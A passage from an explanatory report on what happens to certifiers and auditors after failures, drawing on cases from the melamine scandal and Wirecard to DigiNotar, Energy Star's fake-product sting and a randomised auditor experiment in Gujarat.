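Foreign buyers reacted much more strongly. The working paper *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) uses export records and official inspection reports to follow Chinese dairy firms after the scandal. Contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the trend for the country's industry. The spillover onto uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, or a fall of about 54% if the two figures are on the same scale. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they had not inspected.

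The 84% and 64% figures come from the working paper. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022) call the spillovers "sizable" in the abstract of the version published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, but give no percentages there, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

A clean inspection result may not have helped because foreign buyers no longer believed the Chinese inspectors. The agency that announced the test results had exempted eight of the contaminated firms from inspection. Jin and colleagues mention import bans as a simpler possible explanation. About 30 countries and regions banned, suspended or withdrew imports of Chinese dairy products. A company cannot sell a banned product even to customers who trust it, so the fall in exports reflects governments' decisions as well as buyers' opinions.

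Bai and colleagues found signs that opinions mattered. The spillover was smaller in countries where people had better information about which firms were involved, and new firms suffered more than established ones. Better-informed governments might also have imposed narrower bans, so this evidence does not fully separate the effect of opinions from the effect of bans. The firms were linked by nationality rather than by a certification mark, as were Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes-Benz when American buyers turned against German carmakers.

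### Where Chinese parents went instead

*Why Advertising Safety Isn't Safe*, from INSEAD Knowledge, reports that many parents in China began to make soybean milk or buy formula from abroad. Sanlu's chairwoman received a life sentence, but confidence in domestic formula stayed low. Distrust was also expensive. Nine years after the scandal, Caixin Global reported that parents in mainland China spent around 40% of the average monthly household income on formula, while even the most expensive European formulas cost parents in Europe only 1–3% of theirs. Foreign brands account for only part of the gap, since European households also earn more.

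The South China Morning Post's *China's parents haunted by melamine baby milk scandal still favour foreign brands* reported that Chinese parents still preferred foreign brands when the coronavirus pandemic began, more than 11 years after the melamine scandal. An analyst quoted in the article blamed the brands themselves less than a lack of openness about quality management and local governments' eagerness to protect local companies. If that is right, a new mark from the same authorities would have had little chance of persuading parents.

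Parents who distrusted one mark apparently still wanted somebody to check infant formula, but preferred a checker outside the system that had failed. Yin, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Consumer preference for infant milk‐based formula with select food safety information attributes*, asked Chinese consumers to choose between formulas that differed in organic label, traceability information and country of origin. People would pay most for an organic label from the United States. *Industry reputation crisis and firm certification* (2023), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, claims more broadly that a crisis in an industry's reputation drives both producers and consumers towards certification, especially where institutions are weak.

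The Chinese government eventually replaced the exemption with much stricter control. Quartz's *Buying infant milk powder is still a really scary thing in China* describes a rule that makes manufacturers register each formula and limits how many each company may sell. Some 93 manufacturers had registered nearly 600 formulas before the rule took effect. The preference for foreign formula has since weakened, according to *Consumer perceptions on the origin of infant formula*, a survey of urban Chinese mothers, but the survey doesn't show whether registration caused the change.

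### Why the reactions differed so much

The severity of the harm explains part of the pattern, because fraud in organic food mostly costs shoppers money, while melamine killed children. But severity can't explain why mothers in Shenyang still preferred titled brands weeks after the deaths, when foreign buyers were abandoning even firms that had done nothing wrong.

The alternatives available to each buyer better explain that contrast. A foreign importer could buy milk powder from another country. A mother in Shenyang could also avoid Chinese formula, but imported brands cost about 30 yuan more per kilogram, and mothers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to choose them. A mother who could not afford imports had to choose among Chinese brands, and the title was one of the few official signs that distinguished them. Buyers may therefore keep using a mark they distrust because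 the unmarked products look worse, and a scheme owner could easily mistake steady sales after a scandal for trust.

Shoppers who have never noticed a mark will not react to its failure, which makes the overall reaction look mild. But buyers who know what went wrong can direct the blame more accurately. Car-seat buyers who read that the tests had been run at the wrong speed kept avoiding the one seat that had failed at the right speed. The dairy exporters' losses were also smaller in better-informed countries. Both results suggest that a certifier benefits from publishing precise details of a failure, even embarrassing ones, but no researcher has tested this by varying how much a certifier discloses.

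Admitting its error quickly probably helped Consumer Reports, which withdrew its ratings within two weeks and gave buyers a clear reason to ignore them. Stiftung Warentest defended its grade in court until it lost, and its label's credibility suffered. But Simonsohn measured the prices of car seats and the German researchers measured opinions of a label, so comparing their results can't show how much a quick admission helps. The seats were also safer than the magazine had reported. None of these studies covers a certifier that quickly admits it approved a product that then killed people.

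## Do certifiers lose customers or pay damages after a failure?

Few shoppers can name the certifier behind a mark, so they can hardly punish it. A certifier's customers are the firms it checks, and some of them may be happy with a careless one. A failure therefore costs a certifier money only if those firms leave, if whoever approved it withdraws the approval, or if a court orders it to pay damages.

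### Today's fee against tomorrow's trust

Certifiers often argue that they would never pass a bad product because their reputation is worth more than any fee. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay and usually charge the bond's seller, made this argument after the 2008 financial crisis. They had given their top grade, AAA, to many bonds backed by risky American home loans.

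*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to show that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough.

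Invented numbers show the basic trade-off in a much simpler form. Suppose a certifier earns 100 a year if it passes everything. Part of this comes from a risky type of product, half of which are dangerous, and the rest comes from routine work. An honest certifier refuses the dangerous products and forgoes their fees. A lax one collects the fees but runs a 2% chance of a scandal that ends all its business. At 10% interest, an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today, so a year of laxity pays if

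fees from dangerous products > 2% × 10 × yearly income of an honest certifier

| Share of full income from the risky type | Gain from a lax year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2% of 900 = 18 |
| 40% | 20 | 2% of 800 = 16 |
| 60% | 30 | 2% of 700 = 14 |

The certifier stays honest as long as the risky type brings in no more than a third of its income. Beyond that, it gains more from each lax year and has a smaller honest business to lose. If the chance of exposure doubled from 2% to 4%, the limit would rise to 57% of its income.

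All this assumes that a scandal also drives away routine customers. If it drove away only the makers of risky products, a certifier with 20% of its income from them would be risking 2% of 100, or 2, to gain 10. Its routine work would then give it no incentive to be honest. This matters for the large testing groups, which inspect products ranging from lifts to toys, because their lift customers may not care what happened to a breast implant.

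The simple example leaves out the effect of a strong reputation, which may make an agency more lax. A plausible reason is that a highly trusted agency can already charge the most for a good grade and has little to gain by looking more honest. As evidence for their model, Mathis and colleagues report that the proportion of these home-loan bonds rated AAA rose over eight years, other things being equal. That fits growing laxity, but it would also fit agencies that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising.

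Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, argue that the value of a rating agency's reputation changes with the state of the economy, because fee income, default rates and competition for skilled analysts change with it. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, conclude that reputation keeps ratings sound, and are more concerned about regulators' reliance on ratings. Their concern applies to product marks too, because when the law requires a certificate, a manufacturer needs a valid one whether or not anybody trusts the body that issued it.

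### A suspended auditor in Japan

Researchers have measured customer losses much better for company auditors than for product certifiers. An auditor is an accounting firm that a company pays to check its published accounts. Listed companies disclose who audits them, so anyone can count how many leave an auditor after a scandal.

Investors may value a good auditor because they trust its work, or because they expect to be able to sue it if the accounts turn out to be false. These motives are hard to tell apart in most countries, so *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) studies Japan, where hardly anybody sued auditors.

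ChuoAoyama was one of Japan's largest audit firms and the local affiliate of the international network PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed in 2005 that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors, who later pleaded guilty. In May 2006 the financial regulator suspended the firm's audit work for two months from July. PwC responded by creating a smaller, stricter firm, Aarata, for clients such as Sony and Toyota, and the rest of ChuoAoyama became Misuzu.

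The searches and indictments had almost no effect on the number of clients. ChuoAoyama audited 471 listed companies in the 2004 financial year and 469 in the next. After the suspension, the total for ChuoAoyama and its two successors fell to 362, a loss of nearly a quarter. Other large Japanese audit firms typically lost about 1% of their clients in a year.

Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, presumably because they had more to lose if investors doubted their accounts. Companies whose president or chairman was among the ten largest shareholders were more likely to stay. These owner-managers may have cared less about outside investors, or those investors may have relied on them to monitor the business.

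Skinner and Srinivasan checked whether clients had followed their audit partners to new firms, using the signatures on audit reports, which in Japan name the individual partners. None of the companies that left for firms outside the PwC network in 2006 kept a partner who had signed its previous report. This suggests that they wanted different auditors and not just a different firm name.

However, the suspension also forced clients to find a temporary replacement for July and August, because Japanese companies must have an auditor at all times. Many had therefore already done part of the work of switching, and a scandal of the same size without a suspension might well have driven fewer of them away. The number of clients had not changed in the year after the searches, which supports this.

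Investors reacted less than clients did. Skinner and Srinivasan found that shares in ChuoAoyama's clients fell only about 0.15% relative to the market on the days of bad news, which is barely distinguishable from zero. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found a significant fall in these clients' share prices and a smaller fall among clients of the other large auditors. If both groups fell, a comparison with the whole market would understate the damage, much as the study of German carmakers would have missed a general loss of trust in emissions approval.

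Misuzu, ChuoAoyama's successor, did not survive another scandal. In December 2006 serious irregularities came to light at Nikko Cordial, a financial group that the firm had also audited. Two months later PwC announced that it would close Misuzu and pass its clients to other auditors. This time many clients moved with their old audit partners. PwC owned the name that all its affiliates shared, and it closed one of them to protect that name. Its chief executive, Samuel DiPiazza, said PwC had given up "a major amount of businesses" in Japan to protect the quality of its work.

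### Clients tend to leave late

*Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the Arthur Andersen clients it studied did not switch auditors until after prosecutors had indicted the firm in March 2002. Andersen, the American auditor of the energy company Enron, is the usual example of a firm that bad publicity destroyed. But these clients were leaving a firm that might soon close, so their departures are weak evidence of what they thought of its audits.

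Share prices don't settle the question either. Shares in Andersen's clients fell after news broke that it had shredded Enron documents, and some researchers attributed the fall to its loss of reputation. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, attributed it instead to a sharp drop in oil prices at the time, when Andersen's clients worked in a different mix of industries from its rivals' clients.

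Germany offers a cleaner case because its law protects auditors from most shareholder claims. In 2002 an investigation found that ComROAD, a technology company, had invented much of its revenue using a sham firm in Asia. Its auditor, KPMG, withdrew its approval of three years of accounts. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that the shares of KPMG's other clients fell by 3% around the revelations. KPMG also lost twice as many clients that year as its average in previous years. Most of the clients it lost were small and recently listed, like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have dropped some of these risky clients itself.

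In 2020 the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. In a magazine survey, 40% of German executives said they would not hire EY as their auditor in future. *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers* (Koch and Großeastroth, 2022) examines auditor changes at 90 of Germany's largest listed companies. None left EY in 2021. Eight left in 2022, a third of EY's clients in the group, and none of the eight was legally required to change auditors.

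Part of the delay was practical, since the rules for choosing a new auditor make it hard to finish the process within a year. The eight companies that left had also been less happy with EY before the scandal. On average, 5.4% of votes at their shareholder meetings had gone against EY, compared with 1.2% at the companies that stayed. The scandal seems to have pushed out clients who were already unhappy, while satisfied ones overlooked it. Across all EY's clients, shareholder opposition to the firm did not rise.

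In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator banned EY from taking new listed clients for two years over its work for Wirecard. It also fined the firm and five current and former employees up to €500,000 each, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). By then EY had already lost Commerzbank, DWS and KfW as clients and had won no significant new audit clients since Wirecard's collapse.

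The damage may also have spread to EY's other work, as it must if Mathis and colleagues' argument is to hold. The University of Hamburg's *Market structure of the German auditing market* (2025) reports that KPMG overtook EY in Germany for the first time in eleven years, mainly because EY's income from non-audit services had fallen considerably. EY's rivals may have gained for other reasons, and the comparison covers only 2023 and 2024.

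A KPMG scandal in the United States had a narrower effect. In 2017 it became public that KPMG staff had obtained confidential information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss* (McKenna, Pevsner and colleagues, 2020) found that clients named in the court transcripts left at a higher rate and bought fewer other services from KPMG, while its other clients behaved much as before.

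Clients can also react to a scandal without singling out the firm responsible. *Tax advisory firms and reputational costs* examines client behavior after a tax scandal involving PwC, using up to 16,102 yearly observations of companies between 2011 and 2017. It reports no sign that PwC's clients were more likely than other companies to stop buying tax services from their auditor, but clients of the four largest audit firms, taken together, were more likely to stop.

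### How far auditors resemble product certifiers

Auditors have the same conflict of interest as product certifiers, because the firms they check pay them, and outsiders who rely on their work cannot easily judge it. But auditors are more likely to lose clients after a failure. Investors and banks see the auditor's name on the accounts and may ask a company why it keeps a disgraced one. Patients do not ask which notified body assessed an implant, so the manufacturer loses no sales by staying with that body. Shareholders in countries such as Germany also vote on the auditor every year, whereas a product certificate often lasts several years, and changing certifier can mean repeating expensive tests.

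Auditor studies probably overstate how many customers a product certifier would lose after a comparable failure. About three-quarters of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed within the PwC network, even though its auditors had confessed to a crime and its regulator had suspended it. But large companies have only a few big audit firms to choose from, so some clients may have stayed because they had no alternative. A toy manufacturer with dozens of certifiers available could leave more easily if it had a reason to.

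### Browser makers can dismiss a certifier in weeks

Websites have a very strong reason to leave a certifier that browsers no longer trust. A website uses a certificate to prove its identity to a browser, for example that it is the bank whose address the visitor typed. The certifier, called a certificate authority, checks that the applicant controls the address and issues the certificate. Browser makers such as Google, Mozilla and Apple keep lists of the certifiers they trust. If the certificate comes from a listed certifier, the browser connects normally and has traditionally shown a padlock. If not, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

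In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certifier, and issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Investigators found traces from 17 June of the attack, which had gone unnoticed for more than a month. The attackers used the certificates to pose as Google and spy on about 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar*.

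Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate issuers, which made even its legitimate certificates useless. The Dutch government had used DigiNotar certificates on many of its websites, and on 3 September a director acting for the state took over the company's operations, according to the investigators, Fox-IT. Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011) reports that a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Its parent company, VASCO, had earlier expected the breach to have little effect on the business.

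Entrust, a much larger certifier, lost its place in Chrome without any single disaster. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Certificates issued before the deadline would keep working until they expired, so websites had time to find another supplier. In a public notice for the Chrome team, Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, wrote that Entrust might regain trust if it showed genuine change.

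DigiNotar went bankrupt, but Entrust sold its troubled public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo, in January 2025. Sectigo (2025) said the deal doubled the size of its enterprise operations. Entrust completed the transfer in September and kept its other security products (Entrust, 2025).

Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from two more certifiers, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, after 31 July 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave much the same reasons as for Entrust. Google also runs its own certifier, so it has a commercial interest in removing others, but its published reasons at least let outsiders judge whether it treats rivals fairly.

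### Public logs, and why the padlock survived

After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Certifiers submit each certificate to logs that anyone can search and from which nobody can quietly delete an entry. A bank can look for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018. The logs can't stop a hacker from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if somebody checks them, but an attack like the one on DigiNotar would now leave public evidence from the start.

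The logs also made the gentle treatment of Entrust possible. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome uses the earliest one to decide whether a certificate predates the deadline. A certifier could backdate a certificate's issue date, but not a timestamp from an independent log.

DigiNotar's collapse did not make people stop using secure websites. Most visitors had never heard of DigiNotar, and the padlock did not show its name. Browser makers protected the padlock's reputation by removing DigiNotar from every copy of their browsers, so visitors did not have to learn anything or change their habits. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Chrome can now change its list of certifiers without a browser update.

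A website can quickly get a new certificate from another supplier, often for free, while a heart valve manufacturer may wait years for a new notified body. Regulators who remove a medical certifier risk a shortage of devices, so they have much more reason to hesitate.

Chrome later replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon because Google had found that many people took the padlock to mean that a website was honest. It meant only that the connection was secure, and a fraudster's website can have a valid certificate. The change had nothing to do with bad certifiers.

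### Two certifiers that carried on

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses building products for a fee, had issued a certificate for the type of cladding panel on the tower. The public inquiry concluded in its final report, published in September 2024, that the maker, Arconic, had deliberately concealed how dangerous the panels were in one of the shapes it sold. The inquiry also blamed the BBA for incompetence and for being too willing to accommodate its customers. Much as in the economists' model, it found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between keeping and attracting paying customers and investigating them rigorously.

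The British Board of Agrément (BBA) was still issuing certificates when the Grenfell Tower Inquiry reported, seven years after the fire. No one could make its certificates worthless overnight, as browser makers can with website certificates. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would assess products and issue certificates. In February 2025 the government accepted the single regulator but refused to let it issue certificates, because it would then have to police its own decisions.

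TÜV SÜD, a German testing group separate from TÜV Rheinland, also kept growing after a disaster. In January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable only months earlier. The group's revenue still grew by roughly a quarter, from about €2.5 billion in 2018 to about €3.1 billion in 2023. German consumer prices rose by almost a fifth over the same period, so most of the growth was probably inflation, but there is no sign that customers left in large numbers. Dams were a small part of the group's work, and German drivers who needed a car inspection had little reason to go elsewhere.

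Legal consequences fell mainly on the dam's owner, Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. In 2021 it agreed to pay about 37.7 billion reais (then roughly $7 billion) in a settlement with the Brazilian authorities. Brazilian prosecutors had charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide in January 2020, and victims' families also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich. A certifier's legal risk depends partly on how much its customer can pay. Vale could afford its settlement, whereas PIP, the French implant maker, had gone bankrupt, which left TÜV Rheinland as the main target.

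### When a court makes the certifier pay

In March 1966 a Californian woman bought a pair of shoes that the magazine *Good Housekeeping* had endorsed with its seal. She wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She sued the shop, the importer and the magazine's publisher, Hearst, alleging that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal partly reversed a trial judge's ruling for Hearst and let a buyer sue the company for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody relies on. Hearst had taken money for the advertising and the seal, which was meant to persuade people to buy. The court held that Hearst therefore owed buyers ordinary care in awarding the seal, although it had no contract with them.

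Hearst raised defences that other certifiers might use. It said calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. The court answered that Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested expert, and that such an expert can be liable for careless opinions as well as false facts. The seal promised only a replacement or refund, but that did not limit a claim for injury. Hearst also said everybody knows new soles are slippery. The court thought this might be a good argument but left it for trial.

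The court rejected two further claims, for breach of warranty and for strict liability, under which a seller is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. It reasoned that buyers could infer at most that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. Hearst had never claimed to check every pair, so the court thought it would be unfair to make the company pay because one pair was badly made.

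The *Hanberry* ruling only allowed the case to continue, so it doesn't show that Hearst had been careless or that the woman ever received any money. Few later rulings followed it. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal dismissed a reader's claim and noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported Californian decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine.

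Claimants elsewhere usually face the same difficulties. They must show that the certifier promised a check or had a duty to make one, that it did the check badly, and that a proper check would have prevented the harm. The French rulings against TÜV Rheinland depended largely on when its auditors should have noticed the fraud. Germany has limited auditors' liability for negligence to fairly low amounts, and the regulator that punished EY avoided deciding whether the firm had acted negligently or deliberately.

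### Would more liability improve the checks?

Lawsuits could make certifiers more careful where reputation fails to. In the example with invented numbers, a certifier with 60% of its income from risky products gained 30 from a lax year and expected to lose 14. Damages could close that gap of 16, but because a scandal has only a 2% chance of happening, they would have to come to 800, or eight years of the certifier's income. The certifier would go bankrupt long before paying that much, and if it expects to go bankrupt at 200, damages of 800 deter it no more than damages of 200.

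Insurance could let certifiers pay larger awards, and insurers would have their own reasons to watch them. But premiums would raise fees, and certifiers might refuse to assess the riskiest products, which most need checking. Skinner and Srinivasan cite American evidence that audit firms behave similarly. Large auditors tend to resign when a client becomes more likely to end up in court, and the client then tends to hire a smaller firm. If smaller firms check less thoroughly, the threat of lawsuits has moved the riskiest companies to weaker auditors.

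Past payments do not reliably prevent another failure. Andersen's audits of Enron failed even though it had settled lawsuits over its audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona for a total of $354 million. That total included a $7 million fine over Waste Management, part of a settlement with the American regulator that was unprecedented at the time.

Liability for carelessness, as in *Hanberry*, should drive away fewer certifiers than strict liability would, since a careful certifier owes nothing even if it approves a bad product. This advantage depends on courts being able to recognise careful work. In the PIP case, three French appeal courts reached three different conclusions about the same certifier within five months, so even a careful certifier could not have been sure which checks would protect it.

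## Which repairs make a certification scheme more accurate?

Stricter rules don't always catch more bad products, though scheme owners nearly always announce them after a scandal. To test whether a repair works, evaluators have to compare the certifier's findings with an independent measurement of the same products, preferably both with and without the repair. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, but most other schemes have test results only from after the repair.

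### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star label by applying for certification of 20 products that did not exist. Its investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the scheme certified 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

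EPA and the Department of Energy ran the label together. For most products, manufacturers submitted their own efficiency figures and declared them true. The scheme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system approved the clock because its energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. An approved air cleaner was shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When officials doubted the unusually high efficiency claimed for a dehumidifier, they emailed the invented manufacturer, which confirmed the figure.

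Sorting the 20 products by the kind of check they faced shows why so many passed.

| Check the scheme required | Products | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own declaration | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| An outside body, which officials followed up | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| An outside body, which officials did not follow up | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An outside body, application never decided | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

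The scheme rejected no products that relied on the maker's word. It rejected a ventilating fan because officials asked the designated tester, the Home Ventilating Institute, which had never seen it. An air cleaner had to meet a safety standard set by another outside laboratory, but officials accepted an email saying that it did. The same kind of rule required an outside test for both products, but it worked only when officials contacted the tester.

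GAO's test is weak evidence of how many real products were mislabelled, because it used invented manufacturers, which had less to lose than real ones. It also did not cover the checks on goods already in shops. Some real products did fall short. In January 2010 the manufacturer Haier agreed to repair four freezer models free of charge, and the Department of Energy ordered LG to remove the label from some refrigerators.

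### What third-party certification changed

By 10 April 2010 the agencies had stopped self-certification and automated approval, according to *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (Wendt, 2010), and they began to require staff review and reports from independent laboratories. Under the permanent rules, which AHAM, the appliance makers' association, dates to 1 January 2011, a certifier must review test data before a product can carry the label. A manufacturer's own unaccredited laboratory could still run the tests if it joined a programme of witnessed or supervised testing, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

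Certifiers had to arrange follow-up checks on at least 10% of the models they had certified, according to *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* describes a system with more than 20 certifiers, more than 500 laboratories and a public list of disqualified products.

In 2023 the certifiers tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, which it reported as a 94% compliance rate. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) breaks both numbers down by product, and the breakdown is less reassuring than the overall rate.

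| Product group | Models tested in 2023 | Models disqualified in 2023 | Disqualified per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, light fittings and decorative light strings | 132 | 45 | 34 |
| Everything else | 1,086 | 29 | 3 |
| All products | 1,218 | 74 | 6 |

The last column only approximates a failure rate, because some models disqualified in 2023 had failed a test in an earlier year. EPA also tests more products from bulb makers with bad records, so the bulbs tested are probably worse than bulbs in general. Even so, shoppers had much better reason to trust the label on a refrigerator than on a bulb.

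The label is very likely more accurate than it was in 2010, because an invented manufacturer would now have to get its invented product through laboratory testing. But nobody can say by how much, because the shop tests before 2011 covered only products that sold in large numbers. A second covert test under the new rules would have given a direct comparison with the first.

If a scheme tests a random 10% of models each year, a bad model that stays on sale for three years has only about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being tested. But if a manufacturer has ten bad models, the chance that at least one is tested in a single year is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A scheme can therefore catch many more bad products with the same number of random tests if one failure leads testers to check the manufacturer's other models.

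Many brands buy compact fluorescent bulbs from the same factories. From 2013, when a brand's bulb failed, EPA required the brand to submit other models from the same factory for testing and document better quality control there. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*, the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully". This is the clearest sign that part of the Energy Star repair improved products, but EPA was judging its own policy, and the rate might have fallen anyway as makers gained experience. When LED bulbs later had the same problem, EPA applied the same remedy.

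ACHR News reports that when the Department of Energy tested water heaters under the programme, no result required further action. The trade body that certifies water heaters concluded that its members did not need more federal scrutiny. It had an interest in saying so, but the 2023 figures also suggest that the same spending on extra tests would uncover far more failures among light bulbs than among most other products.

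### Shoppers still know the label

National surveys of label recognition don't show that the alarm clock damaged the label in shoppers' eyes. CLASP's *Public Awareness of ENERGY STAR Label Exceeds 65%* reports that 68% of households knew the label in 2006. The figure was 87% in autumn 2013 (EPA 2014) and 89% in 2022 (EPA, *National Awareness of ENERGY STAR for 2022*).

People may recognise a label without trusting it, for example because they have read about a scandal. In the 2022 survey, only 57% of people who had knowingly bought a labelled product said the label had influenced them very much or somewhat, and the share had been falling since 2015. GAO's report is unlikely to have caused the decline, which began five years after it. EPA suggests that the pandemic, higher prices and smaller budgets for promoting the label may have influenced the latest results.

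The most serious threat to the label came from the government that owned it. In May 2025 the press reported that EPA might end the programme. A month earlier, nearly 1,100 companies and organisations had urged the agency to keep it fully funded and staffed, according to ACEEE's *Ending ENERGY STAR Would Strip Consumers of Information on Cost-Saving Products* (2025). Fortune noted that Congress had directed the two agencies to run such a programme. Congress later provided $33 million for it, but Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reports that staff cuts had slowed the certification of new products.

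The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed an agreement on 3 March 2026 that made DOE the lead agency for Energy Star (DOE and EPA, 2026). The administration had earlier considered eliminating the programme, according to Marshall's *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE* (2026). The two agencies published a transition plan on 28 August, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) gives July 2027 as the date for completing the move, including the databases. DOE will also take over the trademark and the agreements with countries such as Canada and Japan, according to ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026).

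### Paying auditors in Gujarat to tell the truth

After the Energy Star repair, manufacturers still choose and pay the certifiers that judge their products. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when firms no longer choose and pay their auditors.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions from the chimneys and drains, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

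In practice, almost nobody believed the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind. Some auditors were therefore evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator reviewed the reports only as a formality, and industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them.

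Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The other half stayed under the old system as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report contained.
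- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The bonus needed a single score for accuracy. For each pollutant p, the researchers calculated

d(p) = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

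Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts pollutants measured in different units on the same scale. Each auditor's score was the mean of two averages of d(p), one over the water pollutants and one over the air pollutants. A score of zero meant that the auditor agreed with the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

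The researchers also sent engineers to re-measure some plants in the control group, which stayed under the old system, without telling the auditors. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the invented figures were just under the limit, where they looked compliant without looking too good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

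Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for plants far over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firms reported more truthfully for plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This casts doubt on trying to fix a scheme by recruiting more honest certifiers.

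The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every treated plant got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher fees alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. If plants still chose their own, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the back-checks, and a randomly assigned auditor paid less than the cost of the samples would have little reason to take them. The researchers found some evidence that the bonuses helped separately, but it does not come from the randomised comparison.

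Two features of the Gujarat case may not apply to product marks. The regulator could shut a plant down, so accurate reports of bad results had consequences. Pollution can also be measured again ten days later with the same equipment, whereas a judgement about whether a company's procedures are adequate is hard to repeat.

### Who goes to the factory

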